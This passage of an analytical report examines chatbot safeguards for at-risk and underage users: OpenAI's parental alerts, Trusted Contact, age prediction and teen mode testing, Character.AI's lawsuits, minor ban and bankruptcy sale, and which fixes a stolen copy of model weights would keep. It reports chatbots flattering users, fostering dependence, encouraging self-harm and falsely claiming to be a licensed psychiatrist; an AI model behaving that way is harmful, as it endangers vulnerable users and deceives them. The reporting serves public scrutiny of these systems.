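Human review would be hard to extend to everyone. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning or intent, the work would take 200,000 hours a week, or about 5,000 full-time staff. Sending alerts only for linked accounts is much cheaper, but it leaves out most users.

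Robbie Torney and Jenny Radesky of Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media and technology for families, object that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, they also ask how many families have linked accounts and how OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out. A teenager can unlink an account at any time, though OpenAI notifies the parent.

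Parents who set up the controls probably already pay some attention to their child's use of ChatGPT, so the families who need alerts most may be the least likely to have them. In some families, an alert could also make things worse. Common Sense Media's testers invented a suicidal girl who lives with an abusive father. OpenAI limits what it shares with parents, but even a bare mention of self-harm to a father like hers could put a girl in danger.

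### Trusted Contact

On May 7, 2026, OpenAI introduced a similar feature for adults called Trusted Contact. It lets a user aged 18 or over (19 in South Korea) name one adult whom OpenAI may notify, and that person has a week to accept the invitation (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

When the monitoring software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with that person and suggests ways to start the conversation. Reviewers then assess the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a brief message that self-harm came up in a potentially worrying way, with advice on how to talk about it. The message includes no chat details or transcript.

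Warning users before the alert is sent respects their wishes and might prompt a conversation that makes the alert unnecessary. It also gives someone who doesn't want help a chance to leave or to remove the contact in the settings.

Trusted Contact only works for users who chose a contact before a crisis. A lonely user who confides only in ChatGPT may have nobody to choose. OpenAI could reach more people by contacting relatives without permission, but adults might then stop mentioning suicide to ChatGPT, and the company would have to decide which relative was safe to call. The feature also responds only to self-harm, so it would not alert a friend if a manic user was planning to quit his job and announce a new theory of physics.

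### Age prediction

Teen protections based only on stated age don't cover a 14-year-old who claims to be 20. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) announced a model that estimates whether a user is under 18. Its signals include the age of the account, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists general topics of conversation. If the system decides that a user may be a minor, ChatGPT applies the teen protections, even if the user previously had the adult version.

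TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were soon put in teen mode and worried about their privacy if they tried to leave it. Adults can prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or a government ID, depending on the country. OpenAI says it never receives the selfie or ID and that Persona deletes them within seven days. Adults who skip the check can keep using ChatGPT, but only in teen mode.

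OpenAI's announcement gives no error rate for its age estimates. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026. If 900 million of them were adults and the system mistook 1% of those adults for minors, it would restrict 9 million adults by mistake. OpenAI could reduce that number by requiring stronger evidence that a user is a minor, but would then miss more teenagers. The company says it applies the safer version when it isn't confident about someone's age.

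### ChatGPT for Teens

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI combined many of these protections in a mode for users aged 13 to 17 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The mode applies automatically to anyone who gives an age in that range or whom the system estimates to be under 18. OpenAI also added break reminders, cues that ChatGPT is an AI, and eating disorder alerts for parents with linked accounts. Under its rules for minors, the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

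Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the mode as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features rather than a separate model. The group's Youth AI Safety Institute ran the most detailed outside check of these safeguards, using more than 4,000 prompts from invented teenagers, about half before the launch and half after. It rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for anyone under 18.

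### Did the parental alerts work?

The testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts, then discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. None of the conversations produced an alert, though all contained explicit disclosures.

The longer tests, which ran for weeks, produced four alerts. Before the launch, one account sent 990 prompts, 541 of which psychiatrists had judged to warrant crisis resources. Its two alerts arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, another account sent 450 prompts, 251 of them serious. Its two alerts each arrived within an hour of testing on the relevant topic.

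OpenAI told the testers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. It later told Marketplace that most of the testing might have finished before the controls were fully active (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026). Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts that sent no alerts had been linked for longer than three hours, but it didn't say how many.

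The testers concluded that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how serious a message is. Their evidence can't establish this, because the accounts that produced alerts had been in use for weeks and those that didn't were new. Length of use or some other difference could explain the results equally well. A better test would be to use linked accounts for homework for a month and then disclose a crisis.

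Even by OpenAI's explanation, a worried parent who links accounts on the evening when a child seems most at risk would get no alerts for the first three hours. OpenAI added this waiting time to its help page only after the testers shared their draft. *Report says teen safety features on ChatGPT don't work* (Chatterjee, 2026) had described the promised alerts as going out right away.

### Helplines, breaks and age checks in the same tests

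Testers also ran the same 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource before and after the launch, on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| Reply includes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

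For suicide and self-harm, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77%, though 88% offered some kind of resource in both periods. For depression, the share naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. ChatGPT was sometimes not cautious enough, but it also offered crisis resources for 27 of 30 questions about ADHD that didn't need them.

OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods, so the teen mode may not have caused the decline. According to The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning*, OpenAI says its own data show that under-18 users saw more hotline resources over the period. The testers' finding and OpenAI's claim could both be true, because ChatGPT can display a helpline panel as well as name a hotline in its reply, and OpenAI may have counted panels that the testers did not. Clinicians judged much of the content of the replies to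 be sound.

Break reminders appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, each time in a chat with more than 150 messages. None appeared in three-hour sessions split across several chats. The service seems to count messages in a single chat rather than time spent in the app, so a heavy user who often starts new chats might never see a reminder. Quiet hours worked until the testers changed the device's time zone.

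The mode refused every romantic or sexual role-play request in the tests, but ChatGPT otherwise talked much as it had before. When an invented teenager wrote that their friends thought they were talking to ChatGPT too much, ChatGPT replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." This seems to conflict with OpenAI's rule against encouraging dependence.

To check age prediction, testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over a week, mentioning middle school, puberty and summer camp. None of the accounts moved into teen mode, even when a tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. According to The News International, OpenAI replied that it needs more than one factor to determine an age and applies some protections in the meantime. A week may be too short for a system that relies partly on users' long-term habits. But OpenAI promises a safer version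 when it is unsure of a user's age, and a new account whose user claims to be 13 is a clear case for it.

The institute has interests on both sides. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) reports that it receives money from the OpenAI Foundation, and that Common Sense Media sponsored Adam's Law, a California act named after Adam Raine. OpenAI endorsed the law, which takes effect in July 2027 and whose requirements include crisis referrals, parental alerts and age checks. OpenAI could answer many of the open questions sooner by publishing how many accounts families have linked, how often alerts go out and how many prove justified. It plans to release its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

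## Character.AI's restrictions on minors

In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters, after earlier trying to make conversation safer for them. Teenagers can still use ChatGPT, under stricter rules.

### Characters that users write

Character.AI users can write a description of a character, such as a wizard, a bully or a devoted girlfriend, for the model to play, and other users expect it to stay in the role. This makes some safety training harder to apply. OpenAI tells its models not to flirt first, but a character's description may call for affection and jealousy. A model playing a lover also has to break character to recommend a helpline. The stories can run for months, and OpenAI has found that safeguards weaken in long conversations.

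Character.AI can delete a character without changing the model's weights, because a character is mostly text. *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (Los Angeles Times) reports that the company removed chatbots impersonating Elsa and Darth Vader in 2025 after Disney complained. But someone has to find a harmful character before the company can remove it. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) describes characters based on dead teenagers and one modeled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Epstein character had logged more than 3,000 conversations, and it kept flirting with an adult reporter after she told it she was a child. The company took that character down, but another user could write a similar description and the same model could play it.

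### Sewell Setzer's death and his mother's suit

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, Google and its parent company, Alphabet, that October. According to the suit, he felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot named after Daenerys Targaryen, a character in *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleges that when he expressed suicidal thoughts, the company did not offer him help or tell her.

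Those two alleged failures would need different fixes. Better training could have made the character more likely to suggest a helpline, but only the service could have contacted his mother. Nolan reports that he died minutes after interacting with one of the chatbots, though the timing alone doesn't show that the chatbot caused his death.

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects its characters' output as speech that users have a right to receive. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. She let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

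The ruling let the case proceed without deciding whether the app was defective or had caused the death. The defendants could still raise their speech argument again later. Under the judge's distinction, a missing age check is easier to challenge as a design fault than a sad or frightening line in a story is.

In early 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' suits from Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, the Los Angeles Times reports. Two Texas families had accused Character.AI of psychologically abusing children aged 11 and 17. They alleged that a chatbot encouraged one of the children to self-harm and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time.

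### From a separate model to a ban

In December 2024, Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers and stricter filters. In October 2025, the company still said that minors had a separate model, according to VnExpress' *Hãng phim Disney cảnh cáo Character.AI*, a Vietnamese news report that draws on NBC News and Variety. The company also listed a feature that gives parents information about their child's use, and prominent reminders that the characters aren't real people.

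Character.AI therefore seems to have given minors more than filters. A "distinct model" would normally have its own weights, but a company might also use the phrase for the same weights with stricter instructions. The brief description in VnExpress fits either meaning.

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for minors by November 25. Until then, it would limit these chats to two hours a day and lower the limit over the following weeks. It also introduced an age-assurance system to sort users into age groups, and promised teenagers other ways to use the characters, such as making videos, stories and streams.

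| Date | Change | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Separate model for minors | Probably the weights |
| By October 2025 | Information for parents, reminders that characters aren't real | The service |
| October 29, 2025 | Two-hour daily limit for minors, then less | How long minors could chat |
| From October 2025 | Age assurance | Who counts as a minor |
| By November 25, 2025 | No open-ended chat for minors | Who may use the model this way |
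| From November 2025 | Videos, stories and streams | What minors can do in the app |
| 2026 | Crisis resources, more monitoring of chats, blocking of other users | Mainly the service |

The last row comes from Giella's Newsweek article, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The article describes what the measures were meant to do but not how the company built them, so some may have involved retraining.

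The October announcement changed who could talk to the characters and for how long, without requiring any change to the model that adults use. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, welcomed the ban as a "good first step" but told Nolan that the features that make people dependent remained in place for both adults and children.

The ban also made age checks more important. Before it, a 15-year-old who gave her real age should have reached the model meant for teenagers. Afterward, she could have an open-ended chat only by passing as an adult, and the service would then presumably give her the adult model. The ban probably protects teenagers who obey it or get caught, but those who get around it may have less protection than before.

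### What the Kentucky and Pennsylvania suits add

Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders on January 8, 2026. That October, the state's attorney general released previously redacted parts of the complaint, which allege that in 2025 some characters encouraged users to harm or starve themselves (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). In March 2025, one user emailed the company's help center to report abusive replies.

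If the allegations are right, the changes of late 2024 did not stop characters from giving dangerous replies. But the allegations don't show that the model for minors failed. The complaint says some of the users were children but doesn't give ages in the individual examples, so those users may have been adults, or children using adult accounts.

Oberoi tried to reproduce the behavior but could not. By then, Character.AI had restricted minors' chats and added tools for users in crisis, so the result is consistent with an improvement. But one reporter's attempt is a weak test of a service with millions of characters and users. A test as thorough as the one Common Sense Media ran on ChatGPT would need to vary the characters as well as the prompts.

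Pennsylvania's medical board filed its suit over a different danger in May 2026, after a character allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist licensed in the state and supplied a fake license number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Deleting every character labeled "psychiatrist" would remove only the most obvious cases, because a model that plays whatever role it is given could still produce such a claim in the middle of a story. The company would also need to train the model not to do this or filter its replies.

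More states may sue. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* predicted a sharp rise in such enforcement during 2026, and the law firm representing Kentucky helped lead the opioid and social media addiction cases.

### Whether the ban keeps minors out

When Character.AI announced the ban, Jain objected that it hadn't explained how it would verify ages or protect users' privacy while doing so. Almost a year later, on October 14, 2026, attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia were still asking for effective age checks, which they made one of nine conditions for any sale of the app or its data (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*).

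The states counted 2.1 million American accounts, out of 21 million, whose users had declared an age under 18. This count doesn't show how many minors were getting around the ban. Some of the accounts may be dormant, and others may belong to teenagers who use only the videos and stories. The count also leaves out minors who gave an adult's age, who are the most likely to be evading the ban. The states warned that the company may have filed many children's data as adult data. If 5% of the other 18.9 million accounts belonged to minors, that would add 945,000 accounts.

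Cori Mills, Alaska's acting attorney general, calls the restrictions voluntary and incomplete and warns that a future buyer could circumvent or reverse them, according to Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*. She is in a legal dispute with the company, and the announcement doesn't estimate how many children get past the restrictions. Character.AI could provide better evidence by publishing how often its system mistakes minors for adults, including results from outside testers who try to deceive it.

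Published user totals can't supply the missing data because they conflict with each other. Even a reliably measured fall wouldn't show how many of the users who left were teenagers, or where they went.

### What happens to teenagers who lose a character

Jain also warned about the "psychological impact of suddenly disabling access" for young people who had become dependent. A teenager who had confided in a character every night could lose it at a bad moment. The concern is reasonable, since adults who used Replika were distraught when the app changed its companions, and ChatGPT users protested the removal of GPT-4o. But those reactions came from adults who spoke up, and they don't show how many teenagers suffered or for how long.

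Character.AI gave minors 27 days' notice and reduced their time in stages. A gradual reduction may be easier than a sudden cutoff, though the company set the same final date for everyone. The first limit, two hours a day, was about the average the company later reported for all its users, so it would have restricted only heavier users until it dropped further. Someone who chatted for six hours a day would still have lost four of them at once.

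The replacement features, such as making videos with a favorite character, might ease a teenager's loss or keep them attached to a character that can no longer reply. The teenager could also describe the character to another chatbot and continue the conversations there.

Little direct evidence shows which of these happened. The year-long survey by Zhang and colleagues covered only adults. To judge the ban, researchers would need to follow teenagers from before November 2025 and record their sleep, friendships, any self-harm and use of other chatbots. They would also need a comparison group, such as 18- and 19-year-olds who used the app just as much but kept their access. Without one, they might mistake the effects of a school year or a holiday for those of the ban.

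### The bankruptcy and the Disney license

Character Technologies, the company behind the app, was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The company blamed lawsuits, investigations and the cost of staff and computing, among other things, so its failure can't be attributed to the ban on minors alone. Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, a Swedish report that cites Reuters, says Disney had already hired 66 of Character Technologies' 86 employees, including its former chief executive.

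News reports describe Disney's $20 million deal differently. CBS News calls it a non-exclusive, perpetual license to intellectual property, while the Los Angeles Times' headline says Disney struck a deal for the company's assets. The company's court notice, reproduced in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, explains the difference by referring to the "sale or license of certain assets", which it calls "Disney Target Assets".

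*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* specifies that Disney would get a non-exclusive, perpetual license to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain claims, presumably legal claims the company could bring against others. "License" is therefore the better description of the technology part of the deal. Disney could use the technology indefinitely without preventing the app's new owner from using it too. Realtid reports that the deal excludes the platform and the users' chat histories.

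The license covers the company's AI technology and parts of its safety systems, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale*. Disney would therefore have some of the safety software and many of the people who know how it works, but not Character.AI's users.

The app went to a separate bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed on November 13. It had first offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some of Character.AI's obligations. By the end of the auction in December, it had raised its offer to $24.7 million in cash, or more than $32 million including other benefits. The attorneys general had complained that nobody knew who owned the bidder. CNA later identified its backer as Octave, a venture capital fund.

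The states also objected to the sale of private chats, including children's. Athrappully (2026) reports in *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information* that in a November filing they singled out sexual conversations with minors and chats about mental health, self-harm and eating disorders. The company's privacy policy had allowed it to disclose data in a sale of the business, but the states argued that the company had also promised users not to sell their personal information.

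Leaving under-18 accounts out of the sale answers much of the objection, but it relies on the company's own age records. If a child registered as an adult and the age-assurance system missed it, the child's chats could still go to the buyer. The buyer might also lose the record that identified a teenager as a minor. If that teenager then opened a new account claiming to be an adult, the age checks would have to detect them again.

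Neither sale was final at the start of December. The court had scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete both sales around December 31. On December 3, the attorneys general and the court-appointed privacy ombudsman asked the court to delay the hearing by seven days (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*).

### Whether a buyer must keep the restrictions

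The company is asking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. If the court agrees, the new owner would not normally have to pay for harm that Character Technologies did before the sale. Families with unsettled claims would have to seek money from the bankrupt company or from others they had sued, such as Google. Disney and the employees it hired had negotiated releases from liability, but Realtid reports that the judge put off deciding on these when he let the sale process go ahead.

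The ban on open-ended chats began as company policy, and a new owner can change it unless a contract, a court order or a law prevents that. Smirks and Pangs has committed to maintain Character.AI's "high safety and privacy standards". It isn't clear from the sale announcement that these standards include the ban, so the commitment may be hard to enforce.

The sale contract could have bound the buyer to particular safeguards. In November, Character.AI filed a 48-page template contract for bidders on everything outside Disney's deal. It contained none of the states' nine conditions, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. Those conditions included removing characters that pose as doctors, therapists or lawyers, and not training models on chats beyond what users had agreed to. The final contract or the court's order approving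 the sale could still add the conditions.

The states had limited success in court before the hearing. Judge Brendan Shannon indicated in October that he would overrule their objections to the bidding rules (Rijo, 2026, *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*). In November he agreed to appoint the privacy ombudsman but gave the role a narrower scope than the states wanted (Sullivan, 2026, *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy*). Those decisions concerned how to run the sale and don't exempt the app's next owner from state law.

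The attorneys general argue that the platform can't be sold without the safeguards that consumer protection and companion chatbot laws require. They rely partly on a federal statute that requires a bankrupt company to follow state law in managing its property. That statute applies to Character Technologies while it runs the app during the bankruptcy. After the sale, the buyer would have to obey state chatbot laws because it would be operating a chatbot, even if it hadn't agreed to keep the old policies. Where a law requires less than Character.AI's ban, the buyer could relax the ban and still comply.

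The new owner might have reasons to relax the restrictions on minors. The business had been losing money, and teenagers are potential customers. The owner would also start without most of the former staff, who might have been best able to keep the age checks and monitoring working. But the lawsuits have made minors expensive customers, and Disney now pays much of the old wage bill.

Disney isn't buying Character.AI's app, so the app's ban for minors would not automatically apply to a chatbot Disney built with the licensed technology. If that chatbot were for children, Disney would still have to follow the laws on such products and any limits in its license.

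## Which fixes a stolen copy keeps and which it lacks

Disney's license would give it Character.AI's technology without the app's ban on open-ended chats for minors. Similarly, a stolen copy of a chatbot's weights would lack all of the service safeguards. It would contain any fixes trained into the model by the date of the snapshot, but none made later.

The stolen snapshot can be older or newer than the model in public use at the time. A thief who broke into OpenAI in late September 2025 might have found the August version of GPT-5, or the October version a few days before its release. The thief might also have found a base model, which has had no post-training and so would lack all the trained-in fixes and barely work as an assistant.

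Nobody has published a test of a stolen chatbot, so which fixes a stolen copy would keep is inferred here from how the companies built each one. Tests through an API come closest because they leave out much of the app, but the company still runs the model and can change or retire it.

### Known thefts of model weights

Few thefts of model weights are publicly known, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report in French translation. In autumn 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on attempts to access their weights. No theft of weights from OpenAI or Character.AI appears to have become public.

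The companies treat theft as a serious risk. Anthropic delayed training a new base model to strengthen its safeguards against weight theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people who said staff had raised concerns about OpenAI's security even before ChatGPT came out. In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room, though that case concerns eavesdropping. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security.

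Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is much better documented than the theft of weights. In a joint report with the select committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities "extracted" from American models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* explains that this means distillation. A distilled model has its own weights, so the rule for stolen copies doesn't apply to it. It would learn ChatGPT's way of answering suicidal users only if its developer collected those answers, and a developer interested in coding would have little reason to do so.

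### The remedies in one table

The third column of the table covers the case where the thief took only the main chat model's weights. The last column lists what a user of the copy would still have if the fix were missing.

| Remedy | Where it sits | In a copy? | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's self-harm training, from early 2023 | Weights | If the snapshot is later | Nothing reliable |
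| System prompt against flattery, April 2025 | Service | No | Whatever restraint the model learned in training |
| GPT-4o rollback, April 2025 | Weights | Only in a copy of the restored version | Self-harm training |
| GPT-5's training against sycophancy, August 2025 | Weights | In GPT-5 | Self-harm training |
| Retraining on delusions, suicide and reliance, October 2025 | Weights | From the October 3 version | Older self-harm training |
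| Training to notice gradual risk, May 2026 | Weights | If the snapshot is later | Responses to plainer signs of risk |
| Safety summaries, May 2026 | Both | The skill of using them, but not the notes | Signs of risk in the current chat |
| New Model Spec rules and launch tests | OpenAI's procedures | Only their effect on training so far | Earlier training |
| Filters that block replies | Service | No | The model's own refusals |
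| Helpline panels and buttons | Service | No | The habit of naming a helpline |
| Break reminders | Service | No | An occasional suggestion from the model |
| Routing | Service | No | The copied model's own reply |
| Withdrawal of older models | Service | No | Nothing; the old model still runs |
| Human review and account bans | Service | No | Nothing |
| Parental controls and alerts | Service | No | Advice to tell a trusted adult |
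| Trusted Contact | Service | No | Advice to call a friend |
| Age prediction | Service | No | A possible response to an age the user mentions |
| ChatGPT for Teens | Mainly service | Mostly no | The model's general safety training |
| Character.AI's model for minors | Probably weights | Only if the thief took that model | The adult model's training |
| Character.AI's filters and removal of characters | Service | No | Any refusals the model has learned |
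| Character.AI's reminders, parental information and crisis resources | Mainly service | Mostly no | Any similar replies the model has learned |
| Character.AI's age checks, time limits and ban for minors | Service | No | Nothing |

Several of the service's safeguards have a weaker counterpart in the model's weights. A copied model can write the helpline number 988, but it can't put a button on the screen that calls it. The button matters mainly because a separate program can display it even when the model's reply leaves out the number. A copy lacks that backup, so if the model becomes less likely to name a helpline after hundreds of messages, the user may not see the number.

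Other safeguards depend on the service, and a stolen copy can't replace them. It can encourage a girl to talk to her mother, but it can't email her mother or have a human reviewer check whether a worrying message was a joke.

Some service safeguards, such as a company's filters or its router, are also models with weights, so a thief with wide access might copy them along with the chat model. The thief would still lack the company's reviewers, parents' addresses and records of users' ages.

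### GPT-4o during the April 2025 update

Suppose someone copied GPT-4o on April 26, 2025, the day after OpenAI finished releasing its sycophantic update. Besides flattering users, that version validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as endorsing harmful statements. The copy would keep behaving this way for as long as somebody ran it, even though OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a different version within days.

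The copy would retain GPT-4o's self-harm training but lack the new system prompt and the rollback. Willison compared the old and new prompts and found that OpenAI had replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording had not caused the fault and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround.

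Missing the rollback would probably matter more than missing the prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's output less than changes in post-training do. It also says that OpenAI adjusted the system prompt for the version that stayed in use, so even a thief who waited until after the rollback would have lacked part of the fix.

The April snapshot of GPT-4o has no compliance rate to compare with those of the GPT-5 versions, because the tests for mental health and emotional reliance did not exist yet. OpenAI ran both tests on the August version of GPT-5 after releasing it. It could do the same with the GPT-4o snapshot if it has kept the weights, but it has published no such result.

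The closest figure is in the GPT-5 system card, which gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 (lower is better). That score is for the most recent GPT-4o in August 2025, months after the rollback. The April version would presumably have scored worse, but the card doesn't show by how much.

### GPT-5 of August 15, 2025

A thief who copied the August 15 version would have a model that OpenAI had trained to flatter less. During post-training, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. The fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 for sycophancy, about a third of GPT-4o's score. In early tests with real users, GPT-5 was sycophantic less often than GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These figures describe the model OpenAI launched on August 7, and the system card has no separate score for the August 15 version.

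The model flattered users less but was still unsafe for delusional ones. On OpenAI's difficult tests, the August 15 version complied with the taxonomies in 27% of conversations about mental health, 77% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, and 50% of conversations about emotional reliance. The stolen copy would stay at those rates while ChatGPT improved. It might also behave like the version of GPT-5 that called itself Anima and helped Lee collect evidence that the world was a simulation.

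On the same tests, the copy would fail about 9 times as often as the October version on mental health, 2.6 times as often on suicide and 17 times as often on reliance. The gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use. OpenAI estimates that undesired replies in real conversations fell by 65% on mental health and 80% on reliance, which implies that the August model gives about 2.9 times as many (1 ÷ 0.35) and 5 times as many (1 ÷ 0.20), respectively. Applying these multiples to the copy assumes that its users resemble ChatGPT's. If it mainly attracted people who wanted fewer restrictions, the harm could be greater or smaller.

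A thief would also have to choose which GPT-5 models to copy. OpenAI lists a fast model, a reasoning model, and smaller versions that take over when a user reaches a usage limit. The August 15 snapshot is the fast model, called GPT-5 Instant in ChatGPT. A thief who copied only this snapshot would lack both the router and the reasoning model that OpenAI later planned to send users in acute distress to.

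OpenAI continuously trains the router, using evidence such as when users switch models and which replies they prefer. Even if a thief took the router, their copy would get no more of this training from OpenAI and would soon be outdated.

### GPT-5 of October 3, 2025

The October 3 snapshot contains the retraining, so it is the best of the three copies for a user in distress. Its compliance rates on the same difficult tests are 92% for mental health, 91% for suicide and self-harm, and 97% for emotional reliance. A copy should keep most of this performance unless someone retrains it.

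In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model that they would rather talk to AIs than to real people. The model thanks them, says it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. A stolen copy could give a similar reply offline, because doing so requires no account, age record or contact with OpenAI.

The missing router would also matter less for this copy than for a copy of GPT-4o. In early October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would send sensitive parts of conversations to the updated GPT-5 Instant, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions*. The thief would have the model the router sent those messages to, and it would answer every message, including sensitive ones a router might have missed. A thief with GPT-4o would have only the model that OpenAI was moving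 users away from.

The copy would lack the parental alerts that OpenAI had introduced four days earlier, the filters on replies and the helpline panels. It would also lack the May 2026 training that helps ChatGPT notice risk as it builds up. A user whose suicidal thoughts emerged slowly over a long conversation would be worse off with the copy than with ChatGPT, even though the October model does well when the danger is obvious.

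### How much of the suicide improvement is in the weights

A stolen copy of the October weights might not keep the full 65% fall in undesired replies about suicide, because OpenAI attributes the fall to additional safeguards as well as the new model. OpenAI's tests allow a rough estimate of how much of the fall the copy would keep.

Failures fell by 61% on the announcement's suicide test and by 44% on the addendum's test for self-harm instructions. Both tests probably ran the model without most of the service around it, so they come closer to measuring the weights alone.

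Suppose the August model gave 100 undesired replies to suicidal users. With the new model and the additional safeguards, ChatGPT would give 35. If the new weights alone cut the number by 61%, a stolen copy would give 39, slightly more than ChatGPT. If they cut it by 44%, the copy would give 56, or 60% more than ChatGPT. The range shows how much of the improvement could depend on the service rather than the weights, though neither number measures ordinary use, since the tests contain deliberately hard conversations.

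The copy might also lose less than this. OpenAI's statement refers to replies from "our models", so part of the fall may have come from routing messages away from older models. Someone running only the October model wouldn't need that routing, because every message would already go to the October model.

### Safety summaries and age limits

Safety summaries are a mixed case because OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use notes that another part of the service writes. All three snapshots predate this training. A copy of ChatGPT's default model from late May 2026 would have the training but no notes from earlier chats.

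The copy should keep most of the improvement that OpenAI reported within long single conversations, because that improvement doesn't depend on the notes. It would probably lose much of the improvement across separate conversations, because it would have learned how to use a warning from an earlier chat but would not receive one.

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors is a much simpler case, because the company could enforce it without changing the adult model. If it did no retraining between November 24 and November 26, 2025, copies of that model from those two days would be identical, even though the ban's deadline fell between them. A 15-year-old could chat with a character on either copy for as long as they liked.

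Character.AI announced a separate model for minors in 2024. If it had its own weights, a thief would have to take those, not just the adult model's, to get whatever extra caution the company had trained into them. A stolen copy of either model would not check a user's age, though it might respond differently to a user who mentioned being in middle school.

### Harmful updates that a copy would miss

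A frozen copy misses bad updates as well as good ones. Someone who copied GPT-4o just before April 24, 2025, would have avoided the sycophantic update, while ChatGPT's users had to wait for OpenAI to reverse it. The copy would still have been sycophantic, because the version from late March already was, but it would have been better than a copy made two days later.

An update that is mostly good can still make a model slightly worse at some things. The October version of GPT-5 did slightly worse than the August version in OpenAI's tests of factual questions and extremism, though the declines are small enough that some may be noise. Someone who kept the August weights would avoid these declines but lack the improvement in mental health replies, which matters far more for a user with delusions.

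A new generation of models can also be worse than the last. In DelusionEval, GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, so a user developing a delusion might have been better off with an old copy of GPT-4 Turbo. But GPT-4 Turbo discouraged self-harm only a little more than half as often as GPT-4o, so it would have been worse for a suicidal user. By 2026, GPT-5.4 did much better than either model on both measures.

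A frozen copy is at a disadvantage because OpenAI's models have improved over time, greatly since August 2025 but unevenly before then. If updates were as likely to do harm as good, freezing a model would not make its users worse off on average. A given copy might be unusually good or bad, but it would not fall steadily behind.

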